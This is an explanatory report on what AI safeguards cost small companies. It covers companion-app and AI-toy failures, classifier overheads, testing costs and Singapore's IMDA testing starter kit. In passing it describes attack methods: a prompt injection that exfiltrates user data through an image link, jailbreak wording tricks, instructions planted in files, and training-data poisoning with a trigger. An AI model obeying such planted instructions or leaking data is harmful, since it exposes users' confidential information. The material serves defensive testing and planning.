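# Affordable AI safeguards for startups: starter kits, shared tools and who pays

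## What safeguards do AI products need, and why do small companies have fewer of them?

An AI safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that makes an AI product less likely to cause harm. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for bomb-making instructions, testing before release, a check on a user's age, and a rule that a person must approve an email before the software sends it. The harms range from everyday ones, such as a chatbot producing sexual text for a child or leaking a customer's files, to rare and very serious ones, such as help with a biological weapon. Large AI companies employ teams to work on safeguards, but a company of ten people usually can't, even though its chatbot may run on the same model as theirs and reach the same public.

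A developer is an organisation that trains an AI model or changes its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A deployer offers a product built on a model, usually one that somebody else trained. Making an AI product takes many steps, and only the organisation that controls a step can add a safeguard there. A small company typically controls only the last few.

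### From training data to the user

A ten-person company might sell a homework chatbot to schools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review that over 100 experts helped to guide, divides the process that leads to such a product into six stages (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

The process starts with a developer collecting an immense number of examples from across the internet. The developer removes duplicates and can also filter out material on dangerous subjects so that the model never learns it. Virology papers are a typical candidate for filtering, since a model that has learned from them might give better help with harmful biology. Whoever assembles the data controls this safeguard, and the homework company will probably never see the data.

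Pretraining comes next. In this first and most expensive stage of training, the model learns general patterns from that data. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so the homework company will almost certainly start from someone else's model.

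A base model does not reliably refuse any kind of request, so developers train it to refuse during post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give answers like the ones they rated highly. In adversarial training, developers write attacks on the model and train it to refuse them. Post-training also includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. A small company can do this part itself if it holds the model's weights, and some providers let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's machines. The homework company might fine-tune a model on a few thousand worked algebra solutions.

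The company takes over at system integration, when it connects the model to a chat window, a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the pupil's words) and perhaps the school's records. Content filters belong at this stage. One program checks what the pupil types, another checks the answer before the pupil sees it, and either can block the message. The company also decides what the chatbot can access. If the software can open only the logged-in pupil's file, someone who tricks the chatbot can expose only that file rather than the whole school's records.

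To release the model, the company either runs it on its own servers or sends each question to a provider through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. Before release, the company can do some red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system misbehave, and it can decide which accounts to accept. A provider that hosts the model can also vet the company.

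The last stage is monitoring. The homework company can read complaints, keep logs and suspend abusive accounts. A provider can watch the traffic through its API and cut off a customer. If the company downloaded the model instead, the model's developer doesn't see the traffic.

### Three kinds of small company

A small company's share of the work depends mainly on where its model comes from. In the table below, an open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

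| The company… | What comes with the model | What the company must add |
|---|---|---|
| trains its own model | Nothing, unless it obtains data that someone else has already filtered | Everything, from data filtering to monitoring |
| adapts an open-weight model | The original developer's data filtering and refusal training, plus any flaws | Input and output filters, secure hosting, monitoring, updates, and new tests after each fine-tuning |
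| calls a large company's model through an API | The developer's training, plus whatever filters, fixes and monitoring the provider runs | Age checks, limits on topics and permissions, security of its own interface, tests of the finished product |

The risks in the middle row are the easiest to miss. A company that downloads a model gets the refusals trained into its weights, but those are much easier to remove from an open-weight model than from a hosted one, and a careless company can weaken them by accident. An earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes models that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code and that afterwards gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. Fine-tuning on algebra is much milder, but the homework company can't know that its model's refusals survived unless it tests them again. Open-weight models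 are also harder to fix. A provider can fix a hosted model for every customer at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch.

Real companies can fit more than one row. The best source on how they combine approaches is *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, which required four companies to describe their practices from July to September 2025. All four run companion apps, chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners. At one of them, Nomi, about two thirds of the models were unmodified commercial ones, a sixth came from volunteers who fine-tune and share models, and a sixth were Nomi's own, though Nomi said it did no pretraining even for those. Another company, Chai, relied on an outside partner to host one of its models and run the safety mechanisms.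 The partner checked what users typed, but neither company checked what the model answered.

The regulator says that a company in this situation may not know what data a model learned from, but can still filter prompts and outputs and is responsible for doing so.

### Why one safeguard is not enough

Every measure so far fails some of the time. Users get around refusals by rephrasing a request, splitting it into innocent-looking steps, or writing in a language that was rare in the training data. The standard response is defence in depth, which Bengio and colleagues define as layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails the others can still prevent harm. They compare it to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together stop many infections although none of them stops every one.

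A second safeguard adds more protection when it fails independently of the first than when both share a weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that refusal training lets through one harmful request in ten and an output filter also misses one in ten. If they fail independently, about one harmful request in a hundred gets past both. But if writing in Swahili defeats both, the filter adds almost no protection against anyone who tries it.

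Even well-funded developers with large safety teams have gaps in their safeguards. In the 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time against these developers' models using prompt injection, a trick that hides an attacker's instructions in the text a model reads. A small company that downloads a model and adds a chat window has only one safeguard, the refusals the model's developer trained into it.

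### Two cases

Nomi had seven staff when it answered eSafety's questions. None worked only on trust and safety (preventing abuse on a service), although Nomi said that staff spent some time on it. It did not check the inputs to a third of the models it used, or the outputs of half, for new child sexual abuse material. It also did not check inputs for self-harm or pornography on half of the models, including its own. It red-teamed only some models. It once had error rates for some of its filters but no longer recorded them, so it could not say how often the filters failed.

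Chub AI also had no dedicated safety staff. It used only models that volunteers had fine-tuned, and it fine-tuned more than half of them further. It did not check any outputs, but as a precaution it picked models that it believed were less likely to generate adult content.

Among these four companies, those with more safety staff reported fewer gaps. Character.AI, the largest, reported 37 people on trust and safety and filters on every model where the regulator, eSafety, expected them. Chai reported six and a half people and had some gaps, and the two companies with no trust and safety staff had the most. eSafety concedes that companies may lack the skills, budget or staff to red-team every model. But four companies are a very small sample, and some of the gaps look like choices. Chub AI had no self-harm filter of any kind, though a keyword list does not need a large team. It also let users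 switch explicit content on or off, so a strict output filter would have restricted what it was selling. The figures are the companies' own answers, and eSafety ran no technical tests, but companies have little reason to invent gaps, so their actual safeguards are unlikely to be much better than reported. Chub AI has since withdrawn from Australia, and Nomi has told eSafety that it will add further age checks.

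In the other case, the Singapore toymaker FoloToy used a large provider's model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to run a $99 teddy bear named Kumma. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear had told its testers where to find potentially dangerous objects and had engaged in sexually explicit conversation. OpenAI suspended FoloToy, and FoloToy withdrew the bear, according to the CNN article *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?* (Bacon, 2025). FoloToy put the bear back on sale before the end of the month, citing a review and a "reinforcement of our safety modules". An academic interviewed for the article attributed the problem to the decision to let a full language model answer freely, whereas other toys may combine the model with programmed limits on content.

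FoloToy had in effect treated a general-purpose model as if it came with a children's mode, which it does not. The provider's own rules may not apply to products built on the model either. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, but Futurism's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that PIRG found these limits seemingly did not apply to other companies' products. OpenAI said toymakers were responsible for keeping minors safe. When PIRG signed up as a developer, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then made a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. Most of the providers therefore missed a chance to check the product at sign-up, and nothing prompted the small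 company to add its own safeguards.

Safeguards had improved only slightly a year later. Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids?* reports that PIRG's 2026 tests of seven toys found better safety features in some and weak ones in others. Two of the seven still gave sexually explicit information. Common Sense Media, another advocacy group, failed all five toys that it tested with more than 600 prompts. By early December 2026 Amazon was removing most child-targeted chatbot toys from its US site and had begun to require approval before a brand could list one, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers Lurking*. The removals included Miko, even though its engineers had told reporters for WSB-TV's *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’* that they designed their model from scratch.

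### What holds small teams back

Nobody has good figures on this. Bengio and colleagues list the robustness of safeguards in practice for small and medium-sized enterprises as an open question. Most of the direct evidence on the obstacles comes from one meeting of experts and one close study of a startup.

Mozilla and Columbia University held the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. Just over 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists took part, after a smaller group had prepared for six weeks. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) sets out the obstacles for people who build products on open models, drawing partly on the AI Alliance, an industry group.

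The main complaint is the lack of standards. Safety tools duplicate one another and often do not work together, so developers spend time, and therefore money, making them fit. Datasets categorize harms differently, so anyone combining two of them has to relabel the examples. This affects users of open models most, because most models behind an API already come with some filtering of inputs and outputs, while downloaded models do not. New uses and risks also appear so fast that safeguards soon go out of date, and somebody has to keep updating them. The convening's survey of tools also found gaps that a small team could not fill however hard it worked. Existing filters mostly handled English text in chatbots, and there was no open benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) for child safety.

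This is informed opinion, not a survey of small companies. Many participants came from organisations that publish or promote open models, such as Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, and had an interest in blaming the problem on missing tools rather than on openness itself. The inventory of tools also dates from late 2024 and early 2025, which is old for this field. Still, the point about built-in filters doesn't depend on who makes it, because it follows from how the two kinds of model reach customers.

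In *Security by Design Principles for AI Startups*, a study for the Alexandra Institute in Denmark, Krog, Hvass and colleagues (2026) followed Hipako, a startup that sells software to automate compliance work, using interviews, workshops and a security test. The test shows why a good model is not enough. An attacker plants an instruction in material that the chatbot will read. The instruction makes the model end its answer with a link to a tiny image on the attacker's server, and write the user's confidential information into the link's address. When the chat window tries to display the image, it sends that address to the attacker. The researchers demonstrated the weakness in Hipako's product with garak, a free program that runs known attacks against a chatbot. The fix was to stop the chat window from loading images from other sites, which took no new model or safety department. But the weakness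 was in Hipako's own interface, so no model provider could have fixed it.

Hipako already suspected the weakness, and one of its founders has a strong background in cybersecurity, but the founders said they had been too short of time to fix it earlier. An early-stage company has to find out whether anyone wants its product before it has the resources to build it properly, and customers don't reward the extra work. "No one pays you for having the best secure product," one founder said. The founders couldn't afford to build their own language model, so they relied on large providers, whose baseline security they would have struggled to reproduce. Clients still asked whether those providers could read their data.

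Krog and colleagues also worked with Hipako and one other startup to try out a method for listing threats to an AI system. Hipako's developer, who had done such exercises before, found it straightforward and still learned of AI-specific threats new to the team. The second company had no security experience and at first found the method complex, although an automated version helped it get started. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Hipako is probably better prepared than most firms of its size.

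## What does a safeguard cost, and why does it cost small companies more?

Hipako's founders put off a fix because they were short of time, which for a startup is much the same as being short of money. The homework company would face the same choice over something as simple as an output filter. Someone has to write down what the filter should block, build it or adapt an existing one, and test it before release. Once the filter is running, every answer takes a little more computing and arrives a little later. A person has to look at some of the flagged cases, and some pupils who asked nothing wrong get a refusal and stop using the product. After each change of model the company has to test again. (Filtering training data and complying with AI laws also cost money, but the first bill goes to whoever trains the model and the second depends on where a company sells.)

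Some of these costs grow with the number of requests. Others are fixed costs, which stay the same however many users a product has. The cost per request is therefore

F/N + c

where F is the fixed cost per year, N is the number of requests per year, and c is the cost of checking one request.

Suppose, as an invented example, that F is $200,000, about the cost of one well-paid engineer, and c is $0.0002. A firm with one million requests a year pays about 20 cents per request. A firm with one billion pays 0.04 cents, about one five-hundredth as much. Each check costs both firms the same, so the difference comes entirely from F/N.

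In reality the larger firm would spend far more than $200,000, but even at $20 million it would pay only about 2 cents per request, a tenth of what the small firm pays. The small firm can't shrink F in proportion to its size, because a filter for a thousand pupils has to recognise the same tricks as a filter for a million. It can only cut F by skipping some of the work, as Nomi and Chub AI did with much of theirs.

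### Running a filter is cheap

The invented value of c is close to real prices. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open-weight guard model, a separate model that flags inputs or outputs that break a policy. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page lists the smaller version at 7.5 cents per million tokens read and 30 cents per million written. A check that reads 2,000 tokens of policy and conversation and writes 200 tokens of reasoning therefore costs $0.00021. The same check costs $0.0003 on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small general-purpose model, at the price that *AI #189*, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, gave in October 2026. A company with a million requests a year would spend $210 to $300 to check them all.

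Large companies tend to report the cost of checking as a share of computing instead. OpenAI reported in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* that safety reasoning took up to 16% of computing in some of its recent launches. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detail, including how it brought the cost down.

### How Anthropic cut the cost of its classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are guard models that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules for what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack but refused too many requests and needed too much computing.

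The next version was practical but still expensive. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that it added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, even though they had built the classifiers on a smaller Claude model to save money. It also refused an extra 0.38% of conversations in a sample of 5,000. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. A 23.7% overhead would add almost $24,000 a year to a company's $100,000 model bill.

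*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) then compared that design with three successors. A serious weakness here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Real requests refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
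| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The first change was to use a classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. Attackers had learned to make the model write in code, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. A classifier that sees both is harder to fool, but the change raised the cost by half because a larger model now had to read every answer.

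The third design used a small classifier to screen all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a classifier roughly three times as large. The small classifier can err toward flagging too much, because a false alarm leads only to a second check, not a refusal. This design cost 5.4 times less than the second one, though the updated larger classifier accounted for a threefold saving by itself.

The last saving came from linear probes. While a model writes an answer, it computes many internal numbers, called activations, and normally discards them. A linear probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.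 In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends 5.5% of it to the classifier.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead at roughly 1% of computing, which fits the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The company also advertises a fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the table shows that the earlier design refused only 0.073% of requests in actual use, so most of the improvement seems to have come before the redesign. The final system also refuses slightly more than the one before it.

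A small company can copy part of this by putting a cheap filter in front of an expensive one. Probes are harder to copy because they need the model's activations, which a company that calls a model through an API doesn't receive. Only the provider can add a probe there. Google has added them to its production models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A company that runs an open-weight model can read the activations, but it has to train a probe for that particular model, which takes labelled examples of harmful and harmless conversations.

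The 1% also leaves out the cost of inventing the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, which is about four times Nomi's staff of seven. They surely had other work too, but a company of Nomi's size could not have attempted the project.

Building an ordinary classifier takes labour too. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform a guard model that works directly from a written policy. If labelling one example takes a minute, labelling 30,000 takes 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one person.

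### Delay, review and refused customers

Checking an answer only after it is complete delays it for the user. Anthropic's classifiers avoid most of this delay by checking the text in batches while the model writes it, although a single false alarm then cuts off the rest of the answer. Guard models that reason before they decide are slower. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard can take a lot of time and computing, and for its own products it uses small, fast classifiers to select content for closer review.

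Human review can cost more than the filter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends three minutes on each flagged case, or $1.50. If the filter flags 0.05% of requests, review adds 0.075 cents to the average request, more than three times the cost of the automatic check. If a cruder filter flags 1%, review adds 1.5 cents. This part of c is the same for a large company with an equally good filter, but a small company has too few cases to occupy a full-time reviewer. At 0.05%, a million requests a year produce only about ten cases a week. Yet if a pupil writes about self-harm on a Saturday night, somebody should see it before Monday, and keeping a person on call for such cases is a fixed cost.

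When a safeguard refuses customers, the company bears a cost that doesn't appear on any invoice. In a million requests, a refusal rate of 0.38% would mean 3,800 refusals, and a rate of 0.05% would mean 500. An average rate can also hide differences between kinds of requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, which would matter more to a company that helps with chemistry homework than to one that books hotels.

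Large companies can also more easily find out how often their filters are wrong. Anthropic measured its final system on a month of Claude traffic. If the true refusal rate were 0.05%, a small company that reviewed 5,000 conversations would expect to find two or three refusals, too few to tell whether its latest change had made the filter better or worse.

### Testing a chatbot costs dollars, testing an agent can cost thousands

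The cheapest automated tests cost very little. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) gives prices for four automated tests of medical chatbots. Stress-testing a model on 100 medical questions cost $8 to $12 in API fees, a 415-item bias test cost $10, 81 attempts to make a model reveal private information cost $5, and a test for made-up facts cost $10 to $15. The four tests together cost $33 to $42.

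Testing agents can be expensive. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as browsing websites or changing a customer's booking, and the tester pays for every step. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, collects published prices. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests agents under standard conditions, spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks. This covered 21,730 attempts, at less than $2 each. One complete run of a benchmark of airline customer service cost between 31 cents and $180, depending on the model and the software around it. A run of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, cost up to $2,829, and a run of PaperBench, in which an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, cost about $9,500.

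Most of these benchmarks measure ability rather than safety, and a startup has no reason to buy the most expensive ones. *SecProbe*, which tests coding agents on security vulnerabilities, is closer to what a small software company might need. *SecProbe* (2026) estimates that it would cost about $5,000 to run 353 tasks once on nine models, each in two setups. A company with one model and one setup would pay about $280 for the same tasks. That is affordable, but the company would have to pay it again each time it changed models.

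Tests often need to be run more than once. If a certain trick makes an agent leak a customer's file one time in ten, a single run has a 10% chance of catching the leak, and eight runs have a 57% chance. On one benchmark that the Hugging Face article discusses, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight. Eight runs would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. The company with the $280 test would spend roughly $27,000 a year if it ran the test eight times every month, which is a significant expense for a startup but trivial for a large developer.

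Researchers have shrunk fixed-question tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping the ranking of the models nearly the same. For agent tests, the largest known reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that limiting an agent's computing can hide what it is able to do, both in cyber tasks and in other areas such as software engineering and healthcare. A company that stops every test after a few steps may therefore conclude that its agent can't do something that a patient attacker would get it to do.

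### People who attack for a living

Automated tests mostly cover known attacks. To find new ones, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for breaking its classifiers, with a top payment of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the round. Participants received eight forbidden questions about weapons and looked for one method that would get detailed answers to all of them.

They spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work, but no method that got the system to answer all eight questions. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, this work would cost about $174,000, nearly all of F in the invented example. Anthropic paid for results rather than hours and may well have spent less. Still, a small company that hired one expert for two days could easily have found nothing wrong with this system and learned very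 little from the result.

A bounty programme can miss weaknesses even after hundreds of thousands of attempts. The bounty hunters found no universal method against the third design in the table, but experts working outside the programme found one, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Anthropic had also brought in testers from AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI.

Most small companies don't need red teaming on this scale. The homework company's most likely problems are sexual content and leaked school records, and a free program like garak can find some common weaknesses in an afternoon, as Hipako's case showed. Expensive red teaming matters to a company whose product could significantly help someone planning a serious attack. Even a very small company can be in that position, for example if it fine-tunes an open-weight model for biologists.

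### Cheaper computing helps large companies more

The price of AI is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, by Roodman and Bye (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. That cost fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The fall is fastest just after a model first reaches a score and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

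How fast prices fall also depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that they fall 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only about 3-fold on another. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. But even the slowest of these rates would make a guard model of fixed quality very cheap within a few years.

Cheaper computing lowers c in the formula but leaves most of F unchanged. Suppose c falls 13-fold in the invented example while F stays at $200,000. The large firm's cost per request drops by almost half, from 0.04 to about 0.02 cents, while the small firm still pays about 20 cents. Both firms save money, but the small firm's cost per request goes from 500 times the large firm's to about 930 times.

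Falling prices help testing less than filtering. Running a test of the same difficulty on a model of the same quality gets cheaper over time, but a company has to test the model it sells, which is usually a recent one, and agents that work for longer need longer tests. *SecProbe* therefore treats the cost of running its tasks as a recurring expense and tries to reduce the number of attempts.

The cost of expert labour depends on wages, not the price of chips. Somebody has to decide whether a homework chatbot may explain how explosives work in a chemistry lesson, and a cheaper model doesn't make that decision any quicker. AI can do some of the other work. *SecProbe*'s AI agents write a new security task for about 64 cents, which would buy perhaps a minute of a specialist's time. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues warned that relying only on artificial tests can produce a filter that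 does well on those tests and badly elsewhere, and they recommended that people regularly attack the filter as well. Models have improved a good deal since then, and it is hard to say how much more of the work AI will take over. For now it seems safer to assume that F will fall slowly.

Attackers benefit from cheap computing too. Bengio and colleagues report some evidence that getting round safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. In one of their examples, 250 malicious documents in a model's training data were enough to make it misbehave in response to certain prompts. A company therefore has to keep paying for a filter after buying it, so the F in the formula recurs every year.

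### What a shared package can take over

Fixed costs (F) hurt small companies most, and many companies need the same safeguards. If a thousand companies shared the cost of one $200,000 filter, each would pay $200. But some of F covers work specific to one company's product, which nobody else can do in advance.

| Cost | What a shared package can supply | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|---|
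| Building a filter | A draft policy, labelled examples, a trained guard model | Decide its own rules and how strict to be |
| Computing for each request | Very little, but the bill is small | Pay for the checks |
| Delay | A fast first filter | Decide which cases can wait for a slower check |
| Review | Written procedures, advice on urgent cases | Read the flagged cases and have someone on call |
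| Testing and retesting | Test questions, software to run them, results for common models | Test the finished product after each change |
| Outside red teaming | A library of known attacks | Look for weaknesses in its own interface |
| Refused customers | A filter tuned on a wide range of harmless requests | Check refusals among its own users |

Sharing test results could save money without any new tool. According to the Hugging Face article, companies, academics and auditors pay separately for overlapping runs of the same benchmarks, then publish little more than a single score. The article promotes *Every Eval Ever*, a common format for detailed results that others can reuse. Shared results would help a startup choose a model, but they wouldn't show whether its own system prompt, permissions and filters work.

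Anthropic's experience suggests that this last part is easy to underestimate. Cunningham and colleagues found that mistakes in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was. A company has the same problem if it installs an excellent free filter but accidentally connects it to only one of its two chat windows, and it can discover the mistake only by testing its own product.

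In the invented example, suppose a shared package removes three quarters of the fixed cost and leaves the small firm with $50,000 a year. Its cost per request falls from 20 cents to 5. For some companies, that saving will decide whether they have a safeguard at all. Five cents is still about 125 times what the large firm pays per request, and most of the remaining cost is the time of people who know the product.

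## What is in Singapore's starter kit, and what does it take to use it?

The fullest public example of a shared package is a free testing guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) covers finished products built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. It is more than 100 pages long and comes with free software that can run some of the tests.

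Using the kit is voluntary. In developing it, IMDA drew on a pilot in which more than 30 companies took part in tests of real products, and on a public consultation with more than 60. It also ran industry workshops and worked with Singapore's cybersecurity and government technology agencies. The advice is therefore what practitioners found workable, but nobody has compared products tested with the kit against similar products tested without it.

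Using the kit takes three steps. A company decides which risks matter and sets a pass mark for each, then runs the tests, then works out what the results mean and whether to release the product.

### Choosing risks and pass marks

A company starts by listing the ways people will use its product. It then checks which of five risks apply: made-up or inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and attacks through prompts. A risk deserves proper testing if a bad answer could cause legal trouble, damage the company's reputation or hurt someone. Fine-tuning the model or letting the software act without a person checking makes problems more likely.

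CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, did not know where to begin testing. With guidance from IMDA and the consultancy Deloitte, it decided that its main risk was reporting wrong emissions figures. It also decided to test whether someone could trick the software into reporting zero emissions, and whether the software leaked clients' data.

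The company sets its pass marks before testing so that it can't change them after seeing the scores. IMDA gives no universal mark, because a mistake in a poem matters less than a mistake in a diagnosis. It recommends "hard gates", tests that allow no failures, for illegal material such as child sexual abuse content and for subjects such as self-harm. For everything else, a company can compare its product with the person who used to do the job, competitors, the previous version or the underlying model. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe answers. In Litmus, a single piece of dangerous advice calls for an investigation, whatever the overall score.

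IMDA suggests testing with at least 30 to 50 prompts on a narrow topic and 100 to 200 on a wider one. A company that can't afford a full benchmark can run part of it, or run everything once and repeat only the prompts that gave borderline answers.

These test sets are small, so a chatbot that passes 50 tests out of 50 could still fail about 6% of the time (at 95% confidence). IMDA warns that rare failures take far more prompts to find, but its estimate is too low. It says roughly 10,000 prompts are needed to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. That many prompts would have only a 63% chance of triggering such a failure even once, and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000. No small company will run that many for each risk. If a rare failure would be very harmful, limiting what the product can do is better than relying on testing.

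### What the tests measure

The kit separates output tests from component tests. In an output test, a person or a program grades the product's answers to prompts without examining its parts. A component test checks one part, either alone or by comparing the product with and without it. Component tests mostly help explain bad results, but they can also reveal a fault behind a good one, such as when a chatbot answers correctly despite looking up the wrong document.

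| Risk | On the whole application | On its components |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Share of answers that are correct or backed by the company's documents; whether it declines questions outside its subject | Whether the search finds the right documents; whether the model sticks to them |
| Bias in decisions | Differences in error rates between groups; whether changing a detail such as gender changes the decision | The model alone, the system prompt, filters that remove personal details |
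| Undesirable content | How often harmful content appears, and how hard a user has to try; refusals of harmless requests | Input and output filters, the system prompt |
| Data leakage | How often each type of data leaks, and how hard a user has to try; refusals of legitimate requests | The system prompt, filters, access to stored documents |
| Adversarial prompts | Share of attacks that succeed, whether typed by the user or hidden in material the product reads | Input filters, the system prompt |

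For accuracy, the tester can split a long answer into separate claims and compute

precision = correct claims ÷ claims in the answer

completeness = correct claims ÷ claims in the expected answer

If the expected answer contains five facts and the chatbot makes four claims, three of them right, precision is 75% and completeness is 60%. Many products find passages in the company's documents and give them to the model with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. IMDA compares it to an open-book exam. A student can get an answer wrong by opening the wrong chapter or by misreading the right one, and the two mistakes need different fixes.

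There are two ways to test for bias. Parity testing compares groups, for example the shares of qualified women and qualified men that a hiring tool recommends, and it needs a list of who was qualified. Perturbation testing changes one detail that shouldn't matter and checks whether the decision changes, so it doesn't need such a list. Mind Interview, a Taiwanese startup that scores job interviews, had a testing firm submit the same answers for invented candidates of different genders and races. The firm then applied a US rule of thumb that treats it as a warning sign if a group's success rate is below 80% of the reference group's. A product can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so someone has to choose which one to use.

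The tests for undesirable content and leaks also include legitimate requests, because a chatbot that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. To test for leaks, a company can plant invented records among its documents and see whether they appear in answers. The testing firm Vulcan found that some protections in a manufacturer's internal chatbot worked in English but failed in Chinese.

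To create adversarial prompts, the tester combines things an attacker might want with ways of asking for them, so a little human work produces many prompts. Fourtitude, which supplies customer service chatbots in Southeast Asia, wrote 68 questions on sensitive subjects such as race and religion. Its tester, AIDX, used language models to turn them into 680 hostile prompts, then applied ten attack techniques to those prompts. Attacks can also come from documents, as Hipako's did. The tester plants an instruction in a file, asks a harmless question that makes the product read the file, and checks whether the product follows the instruction.

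### An example: a clinic's booking chatbot

Suppose a small clinic wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about fees, opening hours and preparing for tests, and to tell patients when their next appointment is. Staff will still make all changes to bookings. The clinic and its numbers are invented, but the procedure follows the kit.

Wrong information is a material risk because a patient who follows bad advice about fasting or medicines could be harmed. Leaks and attacks also matter because anyone can reach the chatbot and it can look up appointments. In IMDA's own medical example, the company is less worried about leaks and attacks because only staff use the software. Undesirable content is unlikely, but a patient might write about self-harm. The chatbot makes no decisions about patients, so the clinic checks only quickly for bias.

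It then writes 330 prompts and sets its pass marks.

| Test | Pass mark | First run | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions about the clinic | 95 correct | 97 | 99 |
| The 20 of those about fasting or medicines | All 20 correct | 19 | 20 |
| 40 requests for medical advice, which it should pass to staff | 38 passed on | 39 | 39 |
| 30 messages about self-harm or emergencies | All 30 handled safely | 30 | 30 |
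| 100 attempts to see another patient's appointment | No leaks | 3 leaks | No leaks |
| 40 patients asking about their own appointment | 36 answered | 38 | 37 |
| 10 pairs of questions that differ only in the patient's name | No differences | None | None |

In the first run, the chatbot handled 321 of the 330 prompts (97%) properly, but the clinic still can't release it because it failed two hard gates. IMDA similarly warns that when a product is 99% accurate, the remaining 1% may be the dangerous part.

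The clinic now reviews each failure. The chatbot had repeated outdated fasting rules from a leaflet, so staff delete the leaflet. In the three leaks, the attacker pretended to be a relative or a doctor. The chatbot could open any patient's record, and the only safeguard against sharing it was an instruction in the system prompt. The clinic changes the software so that the chatbot can open only the record of the patient who has logged in, rather than writing a stricter instruction that might have stopped those three attacks.

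It then repeats all 330 tests, because fixing one problem can cause another. The chatbot now refuses one more legitimate request than before, but the total is still within the pass mark, and the clinic releases it. Finding no leaks in 100 attempts is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 3%, so the new access limit is a much better reason for confidence than the test score.

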